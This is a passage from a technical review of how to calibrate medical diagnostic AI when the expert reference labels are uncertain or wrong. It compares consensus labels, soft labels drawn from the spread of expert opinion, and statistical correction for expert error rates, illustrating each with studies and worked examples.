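Many commercial products have been tested against a weaker reference standard than this. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined 36 AI products for analysing eye images that regulators in Europe, Australia or the United States had approved. Researchers had used 167 datasets to test the products' diagnostic accuracy. One grader had labelled 29 of the datasets, two graders 43, and three or more graders 41. The publications don't give the number of graders for the other 54. The graders typically looked at the same image as the product.

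Some of the single-grader studies sought a second opinion only when the product and the grader disagreed. This can raise the product's measured accuracy but never lower it, because the second opinion may settle a disagreement in the product's favour, while errors that the product and grader share go unchecked. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), emphasizes the problems with this practice, known as discrepant resolution. It recommends, as one design, also checking a random sample of the agreements and adjusting the estimates accordingly, much as the Thai study did in its additional analysis.

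The guidance also covers tests for which no reference standard exists. An expert panel may be able to construct one by setting clinical criteria or combining several tests, as long as the panel works independently of the new test's results. Developers can then report sensitivity and specificity. If nobody can construct a reference standard, the FDA recommends doing the same calculations but calling the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

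Not every panel of readers would qualify, because setting criteria for a diagnosis involves more than voting on images. But under the guidance, opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine which method counts as the best available, and there is a good case that a consensus specialists accept meets that standard. The guidance covers yes/no results, not probabilities, but by the same logic a developer who calibrates to a few readers whose labels lack that acceptance should claim only that the scores match how often those readers say yes.

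Under reporting guidelines, researchers should be open about the panel. Sounderajah and colleagues consulted more than 240 people to write one such guideline, STARD-AI. Its checklist covers who annotated the data, what experience they had, and whether they annotated it during routine care or afterwards. It also covers why the researchers chose their reference standard, what cutoff they used between positive and negative, whether the people applying the standard knew the model's output, and what happened to indeterminate cases.

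### When the panel changes

Indeterminate cases can change a study's result, as they did in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. In this crossover experiment, 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once with an AI assistant and once without. The assistant raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against labels from the public repository that supplied the X-rays. One radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays from 0 to 4 without seeing those labels. They put 23 of the 50 at grade 1, which is neither clearly healthy nor clearly diseased. On the other 27, the students' accuracy was 78.4% alone and 80.8% with help, a difference that was not statistically significant in the main test.

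The change came more from excluding the 23 uncertain X-rays than from correcting labels. On the remaining 27, the benefit wasn't significant even when measured against the repository's labels. It had been concentrated on the uncertain X-rays, where the assistant, trained on the repository's labels, steered students towards the repository's answers. The benefit also wasn't significant when the researchers kept all 50 X-rays and treated the uncertain ones as all healthy or all diseased.

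The uncertain cases could matter even more for calibration, because the same panel readings give different targets depending on how grade 1 is counted. The panel found clear disease in 21 of the 50 knees, so 42% are positive if grade 1 counts as healthy. If it counts as diseased, 88% are positive.

This panel was also weak. Before discussion, its kappa across the five grades was only 0.18, and some X-rays with identical sets of initial grades received different final grades after discussion. The researchers claim only that the conclusion changed from one expert standard to another, not that their panel is closer to the truth than the repository.

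Even a strong panel has to draw lines that another might draw elsewhere. For macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, Krause and colleagues counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre as a sign of disease in their tuning images, but only those within one in their test images. (A disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye.)

Individual readers also change their answers. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, compared one AI system's decisions with those of five readers at 1,144 possible cell nuclei on breast-cancer slides. The readers worked both with and without suggestions from a different algorithm. Average agreement with the AI was 54.7% either way, but 19.6% of the individual comparisons switched between agreement and disagreement, in almost equal numbers in each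 direction. Olayinka's estimates of how often the AI would agree with a new, similarly qualified reader ranged from about 41% to 65%, depending on the statistical assumptions and on which slides were included. The study had only five readers and five slides, and it measured agreement rather than accuracy. But Olayinka cites a 2026 study of breast pathology by John Shamshoian and colleagues, in which the measured accuracy of an AI depended heavily on who sat on the reference panel.

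Supporters of consensus can reply that all this calls for better panels. The retina specialists agreed on sharper definitions, and their adjudicated grades made estimates of the model's performance more precise. Ong and colleagues recommend more graders, with more experience, and unbiased arbitration, as far as resources allow. Olayinka wants researchers to disclose which readers their results are meant for, whether an AI influenced the labels, and how the conclusions change under other plausible assumptions.

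Much of this reply is right, because a hospital that knows what threshold a panel used can check whether its own doctors use the same one. But disclosure doesn't determine which of two careful panels a developer should calibrate to. A single label also omits how divided the panel was, which some researchers consider information worth keeping.

### Errors that every reader shares

Better panels and disclosure can't correct an error that every reader of an image makes. Krause and colleagues' specialists discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed, so if all three gave a photograph the same wrong grade, that grade became the reference label. Their vote missed 11.9% of diseased images, but that figure excludes any image that all three gave the same wrong grade. The Thai spot check found such shared errors in cases where an algorithm and a local grader agreed, but there the specialists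 could see in the photograph what both had missed.

Sometimes the photograph doesn't show the disease. Diagnosing macular edema properly generally takes stereoscopic images or optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. Krause and colleagues had only flat photographs, so their graders looked for fatty deposits as a proxy, which the team lists as a key limitation. Suppose that 10% of patients with macular edema have no visible deposits. Every reader who relies on deposits will miss those patients, so *b* can't rise above 0.90 however many specialists vote. If a model learned to detect the edema from a subtler pattern in the photograph, it would be scored as wrong on each of those patients against the panel's labels, and recalibrating to the panel would lower scores that had been correct.

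## Second view: calibrate to the spread of expert opinion

A consensus label records the experts' most common answer, but not how many of them chose it. On the second view, a model should be calibrated to the spread of expert opinion, so that when it assigns a diagnosis a probability of 70%, about 70% of competent experts would make that diagnosis.

### What a single label leaves out

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) describes a skin lesion that six dermatologists assessed from photographs. Each dermatologist wrote a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of possible conditions. Two put hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, alone in first place. Another listed only melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and in all, five of the six listed it.

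A rule from earlier work turns such lists into percentages. A first choice gets a weight of 1, a second choice 1/2 and a third 1/3, and conditions that a doctor ranks equally share the weight. For this lesion, hemangioma gets 33% of the total and melanoma 27%. A dataset that keeps only the top answer would label the lesion "hemangioma". Stutz and colleagues compare two models that each suggest three conditions. Both include hemangioma, so both count as correct against that label, but only one includes melanoma.

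The case for keeping the full split of expert opinion is strongest when none of the experts has made a mistake. A photograph may not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, so careful specialists can reasonably disagree, however many of them look at it. *The problem with the ‘truth’* (2026) makes this case for endometriosis, in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Scans, surgery and tissue samples often point to different answers, and experts tend to speak of levels of suspicion. If three radiologists read an ultrasound sign differently, the label could record all three opinions. Forcing a single answer also makes skill harder to recognise. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), when the reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random.

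### A perfect forecast of opinion fails the usual test

Suppose radiologists split 70 to 30 in favour of disease on each of 100 scans, and a model gives every scan a 70% probability of disease. The model's probability matches the split exactly. But the majority label is positive for all 100 scans, so the observed frequency is 100% and the ECE is 30%. To reduce the ECE to zero, the model would have to give every scan 100%, which would hide the disagreement.

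Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, conclude that calibration to the majority answer makes no sense when people genuinely disagree. They demonstrated the problem on a language task in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of sentences, their "oracle" gave the exact share of people who chose each answer. It always picked the majority answer, so its accuracy was 100%, but its average confidence was only 75%, giving an ECE of 25%. An ordinary language model that matched the majority 74% of the time had an ECE of 14%, which temperature scaling cut to 3%.

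Baan and colleagues propose measuring the error separately for each case. For a yes/no question, their main measure is the gap between the model's probability of yes and the share of people who say yes. By this measure, the oracle's error is zero. Temperature scaling lowered the language model's average error only from 0.26 to 0.22. It reduced the number of very large errors, but also the number of cases with almost no error.

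This measure would be hard to use in medicine because it needs many opinions on each case. If 70% of all experts would say yes, an estimate of that share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 experts and about 26 with three. The sentence pairs were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so an oracle would probably have a smaller ECE on a typical dataset.

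A simpler repair keeps the ECE but changes the labels. If the label for each scan comes from one randomly chosen radiologist, about 70 of the 100 scans in the example will have positive labels, and the model that gives 70% will look calibrated.

### Why majority votes push the temperature too low

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this version of the ECE, averaged over 100 random draws of the labels. The paper calls the drawn labels "true labels", but they are samples of opinion and may all be wrong about the patient. Here, "ECE against opinion" is measured with such draws, and "ECE against votes" is measured with majority labels.

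Temperature scaling minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. If experts split 70 to 30 on a case and only the majority's label is recorded, raising the model's probability for that label from 70% to 95% lowers the loss from 0.36 to 0.05, and the loss is lowest at 100%. If the loss is averaged over every expert's label, the same change raises the loss from 0.61 to 0.93, and the loss is lowest at 70%.

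When the labels are majority votes, contested cases pull the fitted temperature down if the model agrees with the majority and push it up if the model disagrees. Tao and colleagues show that the resulting temperature is lower than the one that best fits the full spread of opinion if the model's confidence on the contested cases exceeds the share of experts who agree.

They constructed an example with three groups of points. In two groups, all annotators agree. In the middle group, 70% choose one class and 30% another, so every point in that group has the same majority label. After training a small network on the majority labels, they fitted a temperature to more of these labels and got 0.62, which made the network more confident. The ECE against votes fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but against opinion it rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. A developer with only the majority labels would have thought recalibration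 had worked. Two other common recalibration methods gave almost the same result. Most of the remaining error was in the middle group.

Real networks are often so overconfident that both temperatures are above 1. For a network that classifies small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 50 people, fitting to the majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03 and fitting to the full set of opinions gave 3.18. Fitting to the majority labels therefore reduced the network's overconfidence, but not by enough.

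### Recalibrating with soft labels

The remedy is to fit the temperature to soft labels, which record the share of experts who chose each answer. Tao and colleagues found that labeling each case with the opinion of one randomly chosen expert works almost as well. In all eight combinations of dataset and network they tried, the ECE was within 0.6 percentage points of the ECE from full soft labels. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so the randomness of individual opinions averages out over thousands of cases.

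In the earlier calculation, recalibrating to one expert's labels lowered the score of one group of scans from 99% to 89.15%, which is an error on the first view. On the second view, 89.15% is the correct score if other experts have the same error rates, because a randomly chosen expert would then call 89.15% of those scans positive.

The best overall results came from a more flexible method, which adjusts the score for each class using the scores for all the others. Fitted to soft labels, it had an ECE against opinion 55 to 87% lower than that of temperature scaling fitted to votes. The same method fitted to votes gave little or no improvement over temperature scaling, so the gain came from the labels rather than the extra flexibility. For developers who have only majority labels, Tao and colleagues offer a version that uses the model's average uncertainty as a substitute for the experts'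 disagreement. It cut the ECE by 9 to 77%, with the smallest improvement on a network whose average uncertainty was much higher than the experts' disagreement.

Both ends of the 55 to 87% range come from skin images with simulated expert opinions. The researchers took each image's consensus label and drew nine or five dermatologists' answers from a confusion model, a table of how often readers mistake one condition for another. In the larger dataset, every image labelled as melanoma had a 73% chance of being called melanoma and a 14% chance of being called a mole, whether it was a textbook example or a borderline one. The experiment therefore can't show whether a recalibrated model would identify the lesions that real dermatologists disagree about. The reductions were 71 to 84% on the two datasets with real human opinions, the photographs and a set of sentence pairs. Tao and colleagues suggest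 repeating the test on chest X-rays that several radiologists have read.

### Real disagreement in dermatology

Stutz and colleagues used a dataset of real expert opinions. It contains photographs of skin conditions taken with ordinary cameras, with differential diagnoses from several dermatologists who could choose among 419 conditions. The researchers wanted to know how much the top diagnosis depends on the particular opinions collected. For each case, they used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of percentages for the conditions that were plausible given the dermatologists' lists, then counted how often the same condition came top.

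At a medium level of trust in the dermatologists, the top condition was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of cases. This made the measured accuracy of AI models uncertain too: the share of cases in which a model's three suggestions included the top condition varied by up to 4 percentage points across the 1,000 sets. The usual method, which scores models against one fixed label per case, typically gave a higher accuracy and did not show this variation. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but many cases still had no clear risk level. These results depend on how much the dermatologists are trusted. Nobody knows the right level, so the researchers tried a range.

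They also discussed some of the most uncertain cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information, such as inconclusive photographs, and only a little to mistakes. The exercise was informal, but it supports the view's central premise that much expert disagreement is reasonable. If most of the disagreement had come from mistakes, there would be more reason to estimate the experts' errors and correct for them, as in the third view.

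Missing information also affects models that give a list of possible diagnoses instead of a single answer. Conformal prediction determines how long such a list should be by using labelled cases to set a cutoff on the model's scores, so that the list contains the labelled answer at a chosen rate. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, applied it to 1,949 cases from the same source, with a target of 73%. When they set the cutoff using only the top diagnosis for each case, the lists covered on average 62% of the weight the dermatologists' opinions gave to the various conditions. Some lists left out melanoma even though dermatologists had named it.

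To fix this, the researchers drew ten labels for each case in proportion to the weights and used all of them to set the cutoff. Coverage of the dermatologists' opinions rose to the 73% target, but the average list grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. With several labels per case, the method mathematically guarantees only 46% coverage for a 73% target. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a variant that guarantees the full 73%. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers what experts would say, because nobody had observed the patients' true conditions.

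### Comparing a model with a range of experts

Several opinions per case can also make calibration tests more precise. *Multi-Rater Calibration Error Estimation* (Riera-Marín, López and colleagues, 2026) uses them to create larger, virtual test sets. When there were few test cases, the resulting estimates of calibration error varied less than the usual ones, both for classification and for outlining structures in images.

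Other measures compare a model's disagreement with experts to the experts' disagreement with one another. In *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) divide the average agreement between a model and each expert by the average agreement between pairs of experts. A result above 1 means that the model agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other. They tested language models on 360 medical conversations, with diagnoses from seven resident physicians. The best models agreed with the physicians at least as much as the physicians agreed with one another. In *Discrepancy Ratio*, Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues use a similar comparison on two medical imaging tasks and report that their models outperformed the best experts. But a model can score well on these measures by staying near the middle of expert opinion, even when most of the experts are wrong.

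These comparisons also need cases that several experts have read, which are scarce. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 716 public cases that three dermatologists had reviewed. All three considered the images good enough to assess in 318 cases, but only 78 of those had labels that could be separated reliably into three individual opinions. The 78 were also not typical, because the dermatologists were less confident about them than about the 240 that the researchers had to exclude.

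### When the model knows more than the experts

Suppose dermatologists split 60 to 40 in favour of melanoma on each of 100 lesions, and biopsies show that 97 of the lesions are melanomas. A model that gives each lesion a 97% probability of melanoma is perfectly calibrated to the biopsy results. Measured against the spread of expert opinion, it is overconfident by 37 percentage points, and recalibrating it to that spread would lower its scores to 60%.

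In this example, the model looks better calibrated under the first view, because the majority label is "melanoma" for all 100 lesions. If only 40% of dermatologists had said melanoma, the model would look overconfident by 57 percentage points against the spread of opinion and by 97 against the majority label. Soft labels can therefore reduce, but not remove, the penalty for being right when most experts are wrong.

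Suppose another 100 lesions also divide dermatologists 60 to 40, but only 10 of them are melanomas. A model that can tell the two groups apart gives the first 97% and the second 10%. On the second view, the correct score for both is 60%, but a model that gave both groups this score would lose the information that made it more useful than the dermatologists.

The share of experts who choose a diagnosis can differ from its probability even when no expert makes a mistake. If lesions with a certain appearance are melanomas 30% of the time, every dermatologist who is asked for the most likely diagnosis should say "benign". The share who say melanoma would be zero, although the risk is 30%. Ranked lists help, because melanoma would appear second. But under the weighting rule described above, the second condition on a list of two always gets a third of the weight, whether the doctor thought its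 probability was 45% or 2%. Stutz and colleagues note that, as the number of experts grows, the shares approach the true probabilities only if the experts' answers follow those probabilities.

Experts who disagree may also lean towards the same wrong answer. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* compared ordinary skin images with difficult ones that both neural networks and dermatologists tended to misclassify. Between the ordinary and difficult images, the dermatologists' kappa with the dataset's labels fell from 0.61 to 0.08, while their kappa with one another fell from 0.456 to 0.275. The two comparisons used different versions of kappa, and the low agreement with the labels partly reflects how the images were chosen. But the dermatologists still agreed with one another to some extent on images where they hardly agreed with the labels, which suggests that they shared some of their errors.

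One practical reply, from Stutz and colleagues, is that calibrating to aggregated expert opinion is the best developers can hope for when they never observe the truth. This may justify using the spread of opinion as a substitute for the truth, but a score of 60% would still be wrong for a lesion with a 97% chance of being cancer.

### Conditions with no further fact

A stronger reply is that some conditions have no hidden true grade for experts to get wrong. If 60% of specialists call an eye's retinopathy moderate and 40% call it mild, and the written definitions allow either answer, that split is all there is to know about the grade.

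This is most plausible for borderline cases on scales that require judgement, such as the knee X-rays that fell between clearly healthy and clearly diseased, or the severity of a rash. It is implausible for melanoma, an infection or a broken bone, which a patient has or doesn't have regardless of what experts think. Endometriosis falls in between. The disease involves abnormal tissue, but surgery and tissue samples can give different results, and part of the disagreement may reflect the complexity of the disease.

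Even when a condition is graded on a judgement-based scale, some disagreement comes from mistakes that discussion can correct, such as missed microaneurysms. For such conditions, the best target is probably the spread of opinion that remains after the experts discuss what each saw.

Doctors also use grades to predict what will happen to patients. Whether an eye with "moderate" retinopathy later loses vision is a fact beyond expert opinion, even if its exact grade is not. A developer who wants a model to predict vision loss can calibrate it to that outcome, even if specialists disagree about the grade.

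## Third view: estimate the experts' errors and correct for them

When dermatologists disagree about whether a patient has melanoma, some of them are wrong. On the third view, a developer should estimate how often each expert is wrong, use those error rates to estimate the true diagnoses from the labels, and calibrate the model to those estimates.

### Experts as diagnostic tests

Epidemiologists correct a survey's count of positive tests for the test's error rates. A radiologist has error rates too. They are *a*, the chance of labeling a healthy patient positive, and 1 − *b*, where *b* is the chance of labeling an ill patient positive. The same correction should therefore work for radiologists' labels, and it doesn't require knowing which labels are wrong.

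Under the first two views, a model looks miscalibrated for being right when most experts are wrong. The correction, if it works, removes this problem. The method requires only a few experts' separate readings of each case, not biopsies or years of follow-up, and a developer can collect these readings for healthy patients as well as ill ones. However, it applies only to questions that have a true answer. Hanada and Futami limit their version to cases where experts disagree because measurement is imperfect, not because several labels are equally valid.

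Error rates are hard to estimate when nobody knows the truth. Walter and Irwig, in *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*, cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard. They warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right, because this biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Suppose the senior clinician has *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.90, half of 1,000 patients are ill, and a junior colleague never makes a mistake. The senior calls 475 patients positive, 25 of them healthy, and 525 negative, 50 of them ill. Judged against the senior, the junior appears to miss about 5% of ill patients and raise false alarms in about 10% of healthy ones.

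The alternative is to treat nobody as right and to infer everyone's error rates from how their answers agree and differ.

### Why one reader is not enough

Whether this inference is possible depends first on how the number of independent frequencies in the data compares with the number of unknowns the developer needs to estimate.

| Readings | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 1 | 3 |
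| Two readers | 3 | 5 |
| Two readers, two groups of patients | 6 | 6 |
| Three readers | 7 | 7 |
| Four readers | 15 | 9 |

With only one reader, we observe the share of positive labels, which depends on three unknowns, the reader's *a* and *b* and the prevalence (the share of patients who are ill). Splitting the cases by the model's score doesn't help us estimate them, because each new group adds one observed share and one unknown prevalence.

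Two readers can answer yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. The four frequencies add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent, but there are now five unknowns. Hanada and Futami construct a family of examples in which both readers say yes to 31% of cases, both say no to 31%, only the first says yes to 19%, and only the second says yes to 19%. If half of the patients are ill, the first reader could have *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8 and the second *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.7. But the first could also have *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, and the second *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.65. Both sets of values produce the same frequencies, so having the two readers read more cases would not show which set is correct.

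### Two readers and two groups

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests when neither test's accuracy is known. Their method applies both tests to the same people in two populations where the disease is not equally common. It assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations, so the second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its prevalence. This gives six frequencies from which to estimate six unknowns. The method also assumes that, among patients with the same true condition, a mistake by one test does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

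Hanada and Futami use the model's scores to form the two populations, putting low-scoring cases in one group and high-scoring cases in the other. This works even if the model is uncalibrated, as long as the disease is more common in one group than in the other.

Here is an invented example with 10,000 scans in each group.

| Group | Reader 1 says yes | Reader 2 says yes | Both say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
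| Low scores | 1,350 | 1,700 | 765 |
| High scores | 5,600 | 5,200 | 4,340 |

Reader 1's positive rate is 42.5 percentage points higher in the high-scoring group than in the low-scoring group, and reader 2's is 35 points higher. The same difference in prevalence causes both gaps, so reader 2's *b* − *a* must be 35/42.5, or about 0.82, times reader 1's.

The next clue is how often the readers agree beyond chance. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 13.5% × 17% = 2.3% of the low-scoring scans. In fact they both say yes to 7.65%. When errors are independent, only the patients' condition can make the answers go together, so the excess of 5.4 points shows how closely the two readers track it. The excess equals the product of the two readers' *b* − *a*, multiplied by *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the prevalence in the group. Dividing it by 0.82 gives an equation for reader 1 alone,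 and the high-scoring group gives another:

(0.135 − *a*)(*b* − 0.135) = 0.0650

(0.56 − *a*)(*b* − 0.56) = 0.1734

The solution is *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.90. It follows that 10% of the patients in the low-scoring group and 60% of those in the high-scoring group are ill, and that reader 2 has *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.80. All of these values can be calculated without knowing whether any individual patient is ill.

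The equations also have a mirror-image solution, which swaps the ill and healthy patients and makes both readers usually wrong. The developer excludes it by assuming that a reader is more likely to say yes to an ill patient than to a healthy one. The method has a more serious weakness when the two groups have nearly the same prevalence. The positive rates then rise only slightly from one group to the other, and random variation in those small rises can change the estimates a great deal.

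### Three readers

With three readers, one group of patients is enough to estimate the readers' error rates. Their answers can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns, which are two error rates for each reader and one prevalence.

The usual way to solve for them goes back to a 1979 paper by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. Their model gives each reader a table of error rates and treats the true labels as unknown. A computer starts with a guess at the error rates and the prevalence, then calculates the probability that each patient is ill, given the readers' answers. It uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates and the prevalence, counting a patient with a 97% probability as 0.97 of an ill patient and 0.03 of a healthy one. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. The result can fall short of the best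 solution, so researchers usually try several starting guesses. *Weakly Supervised Quantum Error Mitigation* (2026) uses the same model for a problem in physics.

This can give a different answer from a majority vote. Suppose three readers each have *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.90, and two of them call a scan positive, so the majority label is "positive". If half of all patients are ill, the probability that this patient is ill is 97%. If only 1% are ill, the probability is 26%, because healthy patients with two false alarms are then more common than ill patients missed by one reader.

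When there are exactly as many equations as unknowns, the solution usually fits the data perfectly even if the assumptions are false. Two readers with two groups, or three readers with one group, therefore leave no spare data for checking the assumptions. Adding a fourth reader to the one-group design gives six more independent frequencies than unknowns, which can reveal that something is wrong.

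### Correcting the accuracy in each bin

Once developers have the experts' error rates, they can build those rates into temperature scaling. Penso, Frenkel and Goldberger (2024), in *Confidence Calibration of a Medical Imaging Classification System*, did this for networks that choose between several diagnoses. Their main measure is adaptive ECE, which is ECE computed over bins with equal numbers of cases.

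Since label errors don't affect the model's confidence, only the accuracy in each bin needs correcting. Suppose there are seven possible diagnoses and 20% of the labels are wrong, with the wrong labels spread evenly over the other six. In a bin where the model is right 95% of the time, its correct answers match the label 80% of the time. Its wrong answers match 3.3% of the time, when the label happens to contain the same mistake. The measured accuracy is therefore 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.033 = 76.2%. Reversing this calculation recovers the true accuracy, (0.762 − 0.033) / (0.80 − 0.033) = 95%. The researchers do this for every bin and then choose the temperature that brings the model's confidence closest to the corrected accuracies. A more general version replaces the single error rate with a table of how often each diagnosis receives each label.

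Penso's doctoral thesis, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, tests the method on three sets of medical images. The researchers trained networks on clean labels, then recalibrated them after randomly changing 20% of the labels used for recalibration. They used the true error rate in the correction. These are the adaptive ECEs for one type of network, ResNet-50, on clean test labels.

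| Images | Before recalibration | Ordinary scaling, noisy labels | Corrected scaling, noisy labels | Ordinary scaling, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 3.5% | 18.8% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Chest X-rays (ChestX-ray14) | 4.6% | 11.8% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Colon tissue (PathMNIST) | 11.5% | 13.0% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

Ordinary temperature scaling made all three networks worse, and the correction brought them close to what clean labels would have achieved. For skin lesions, though, the correction helped mainly by avoiding the damage from ordinary scaling. Its improvement over the unadjusted network, from 3.5% to 3.0%, is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so leaving that network alone would have worked about as well.

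A hospital rarely knows its labels' error rates, so the thesis also tests the full procedure, which estimates them from the noisy training data. The network learns to diagnose images while also learning a table of labelling errors that connects its diagnoses to the recorded labels. Many tables could explain the same labels, so the training method adds assumptions. It penalises complicated tables and requires the correct label for each diagnosis to be more likely than any particular wrong one.

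This worked on the colon images, where the adaptive ECE with 20% noise was 2.6%, compared with 12.3% for ordinary scaling. On the skin lesions, the error was 6.5%, far better than the 19.1% from ordinary scaling but worse than the network's 4.8% before recalibration.

On the chest X-rays, correcting with estimated error rates gave worse calibration than ordinary scaling at the two lower noise levels. With 5% of labels wrong, the corrected method had an adaptive ECE of 12.8%, compared with 5.9% for ordinary scaling. With 10% wrong, the figures were 9.7% and 6.8%. The correction did better only at 20%, with 7.3% against 12.0%. When the researchers supplied the true error rates, the corrected method stayed between 4.3% and 4.6% at all three noise levels, so the problem was in the estimates. The thesis attributes the poor estimates to class imbalance, because more than 60% of the X-rays are labelled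 "no finding" and there is no reliable way to estimate a table of errors from such uneven classes. After the researchers removed those X-rays, the correction beat ordinary scaling at every noise level. A screening programme can't do the same, because it has to assess healthy patients, who make up over 99% of the people it sees.

### Correcting each label

Hanada and Futami apply the correction to individual labels and take the error rates from several annotators' answers. They replace each label *A*, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative, with the corrected label

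*U* = (*A* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

For an expert with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.90, a positive label becomes 1.118 and a negative one becomes −0.059. Neither value makes sense for a single patient, but ill patients get 1.118 in 90% of cases and −0.059 in the rest, so their average is exactly 1. The average for healthy patients is exactly 0. The average corrected label in a group of patients therefore estimates the share who are ill.

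To measure calibration, the researchers compare the average corrected label with the average score in each bin. If several annotators label each case, they combine the corrected labels and give more reliable annotators more weight. This step doesn't require the annotators' errors to be independent, although independence matters earlier, when the developer estimates *a* and *b*.

Their main theorem limits how far the corrected ECE can be from the true one. The limit is the sum of three errors. The first comes from binning, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. The second comes from sampling, and it shrinks as the number of cases grows, but the correction multiplies it by 1/(*b* − *a*). With 20,000 cases, ten bins and the expert above, the limit on this sampling error is 3.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. The third comes from errors in the estimates of *a* and *b*.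 If each estimate is wrong by up to 2 points, the ECE can be wrong by another 2.4 points, and scoring more cases with the same estimates doesn't reduce this. The developer can't calculate this part of the limit in practice, because it depends on the true error rates.

These limits are worst cases. In a simulation with a perfectly calibrated model and 8,000 cases, each labelled by three annotators, the corrected ECE averaged 1.3%, although the true value was zero.

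The researchers also used corrected labels to recalibrate models on four tabular datasets, with two to four simulated annotators per case. Temperature scaling with the uncorrected answers made calibration worse on all four datasets. With corrected labels, it improved calibration on three but raised the ECE on the fourth from 10.7% to 12.1%. A more flexible method groups cases by score and replaces each score with its group's average corrected label. This lowered the ECE on the four datasets from between 6.4% and 10.7% to between 0.8% and 2.4%. With uncorrected answers, the same method gave an ECE between 9.1% and 11.4%.

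The comparison suggests that temperature scaling can't correct every kind of miscalibration even when the labels are right, because it adjusts only one number. The flexible method performed well, but the simulated annotators erred independently and at constant rates, as the method assumes.

In a harder test, Hanada and Futami used real human mistakes from CIFAR-10N, a set of 50,000 small photographs, each labelled by three people. The task was to tell animals from vehicles, and they treated the benchmark's original labels as the truth. Before recalibration, the model's ECE was 2.8% against the three people's answers and 2.1% against the benchmark labels. Recalibrating to the people's average answers cut the ECE against their answers to 0.5% but raised the ECE against the benchmark labels to 4.4%. Recalibrating to corrected labels instead raised the ECE against the people's answers to 4.3%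 and cut the ECE against the benchmark labels to 0.5%.

A developer who treated the people's answers as correct would have chosen the worse model. The corrected ECE, which uses the same answers, was 4.7% for the first recalibration and 0.5% for the second, so it would have led the developer to the better one. Earlier research had found that the mistakes in this dataset depend on the image, so the correction seems to have worked even though its assumptions didn't fully hold. But the labels came from crowd workers, and almost anyone can tell a horse from a truck in a clear picture. The correction may work much less well on radiologists' mistakes about faint tumours.

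### Using agreement without error rates

Two other recent methods avoid estimating *a* and *b* and rely on agreement to decide which labels to trust.

In *LWCAL*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recalibrate a model while giving less weight to labels that its scores contradict. They tested this on nine tabular tasks with artificial label errors. For random forests, the average ECE fell from 18.8% to 11.3%, compared with 5.7% after recalibration with clean labels. The method worked well when 10% of the labels were wrong, but raised the ECE slightly at 40%. It also helped less when positive cases were mislabelled more often than negative ones. In principle, its weakness is that it also gives less weight to an expert's correct label when that label contradicts one of the model's confident mistakes.

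In *Ensemble-based label adjudication (EBLA)*, Gutierrez and Papa (2026) start with the cases on which two imperfect measurements agree. If each is wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, only 3% of the shared answers are wrong. The researchers train five different classifiers on these cases and let them vote on the rest. On 569 breast tumours with known pathology results and artificial label errors of 15%, this raised accuracy from 85% to 97%.

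The researchers then applied the method to 281 observations of 45 ventilated patients who could not say whether they were short of breath. The two measurements were a bedside rating of visible distress and an estimate of breathing effort from the ventilator. After the classifiers had settled the disagreements, the measured accuracy of the breathing-effort estimate rose from 81% to 86%. Nobody can tell whether 86% is closer to the truth, because there was no independent record of what the patients felt. The researchers recommend the method only alongside the usual analysis, as a check on how much errors in the reference could matter. They also point out that independence could fail here because deep sedation reduces both breathing effort and visible distress. A heavily sedated patient who was short of breath could look comfortable on both measurements.

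### When some cases are harder than others

A faint tumour can have the same effect on radiologists. Their errors are not independent if they all tend to miss tumours in the same patients, even if they never talk to each other.

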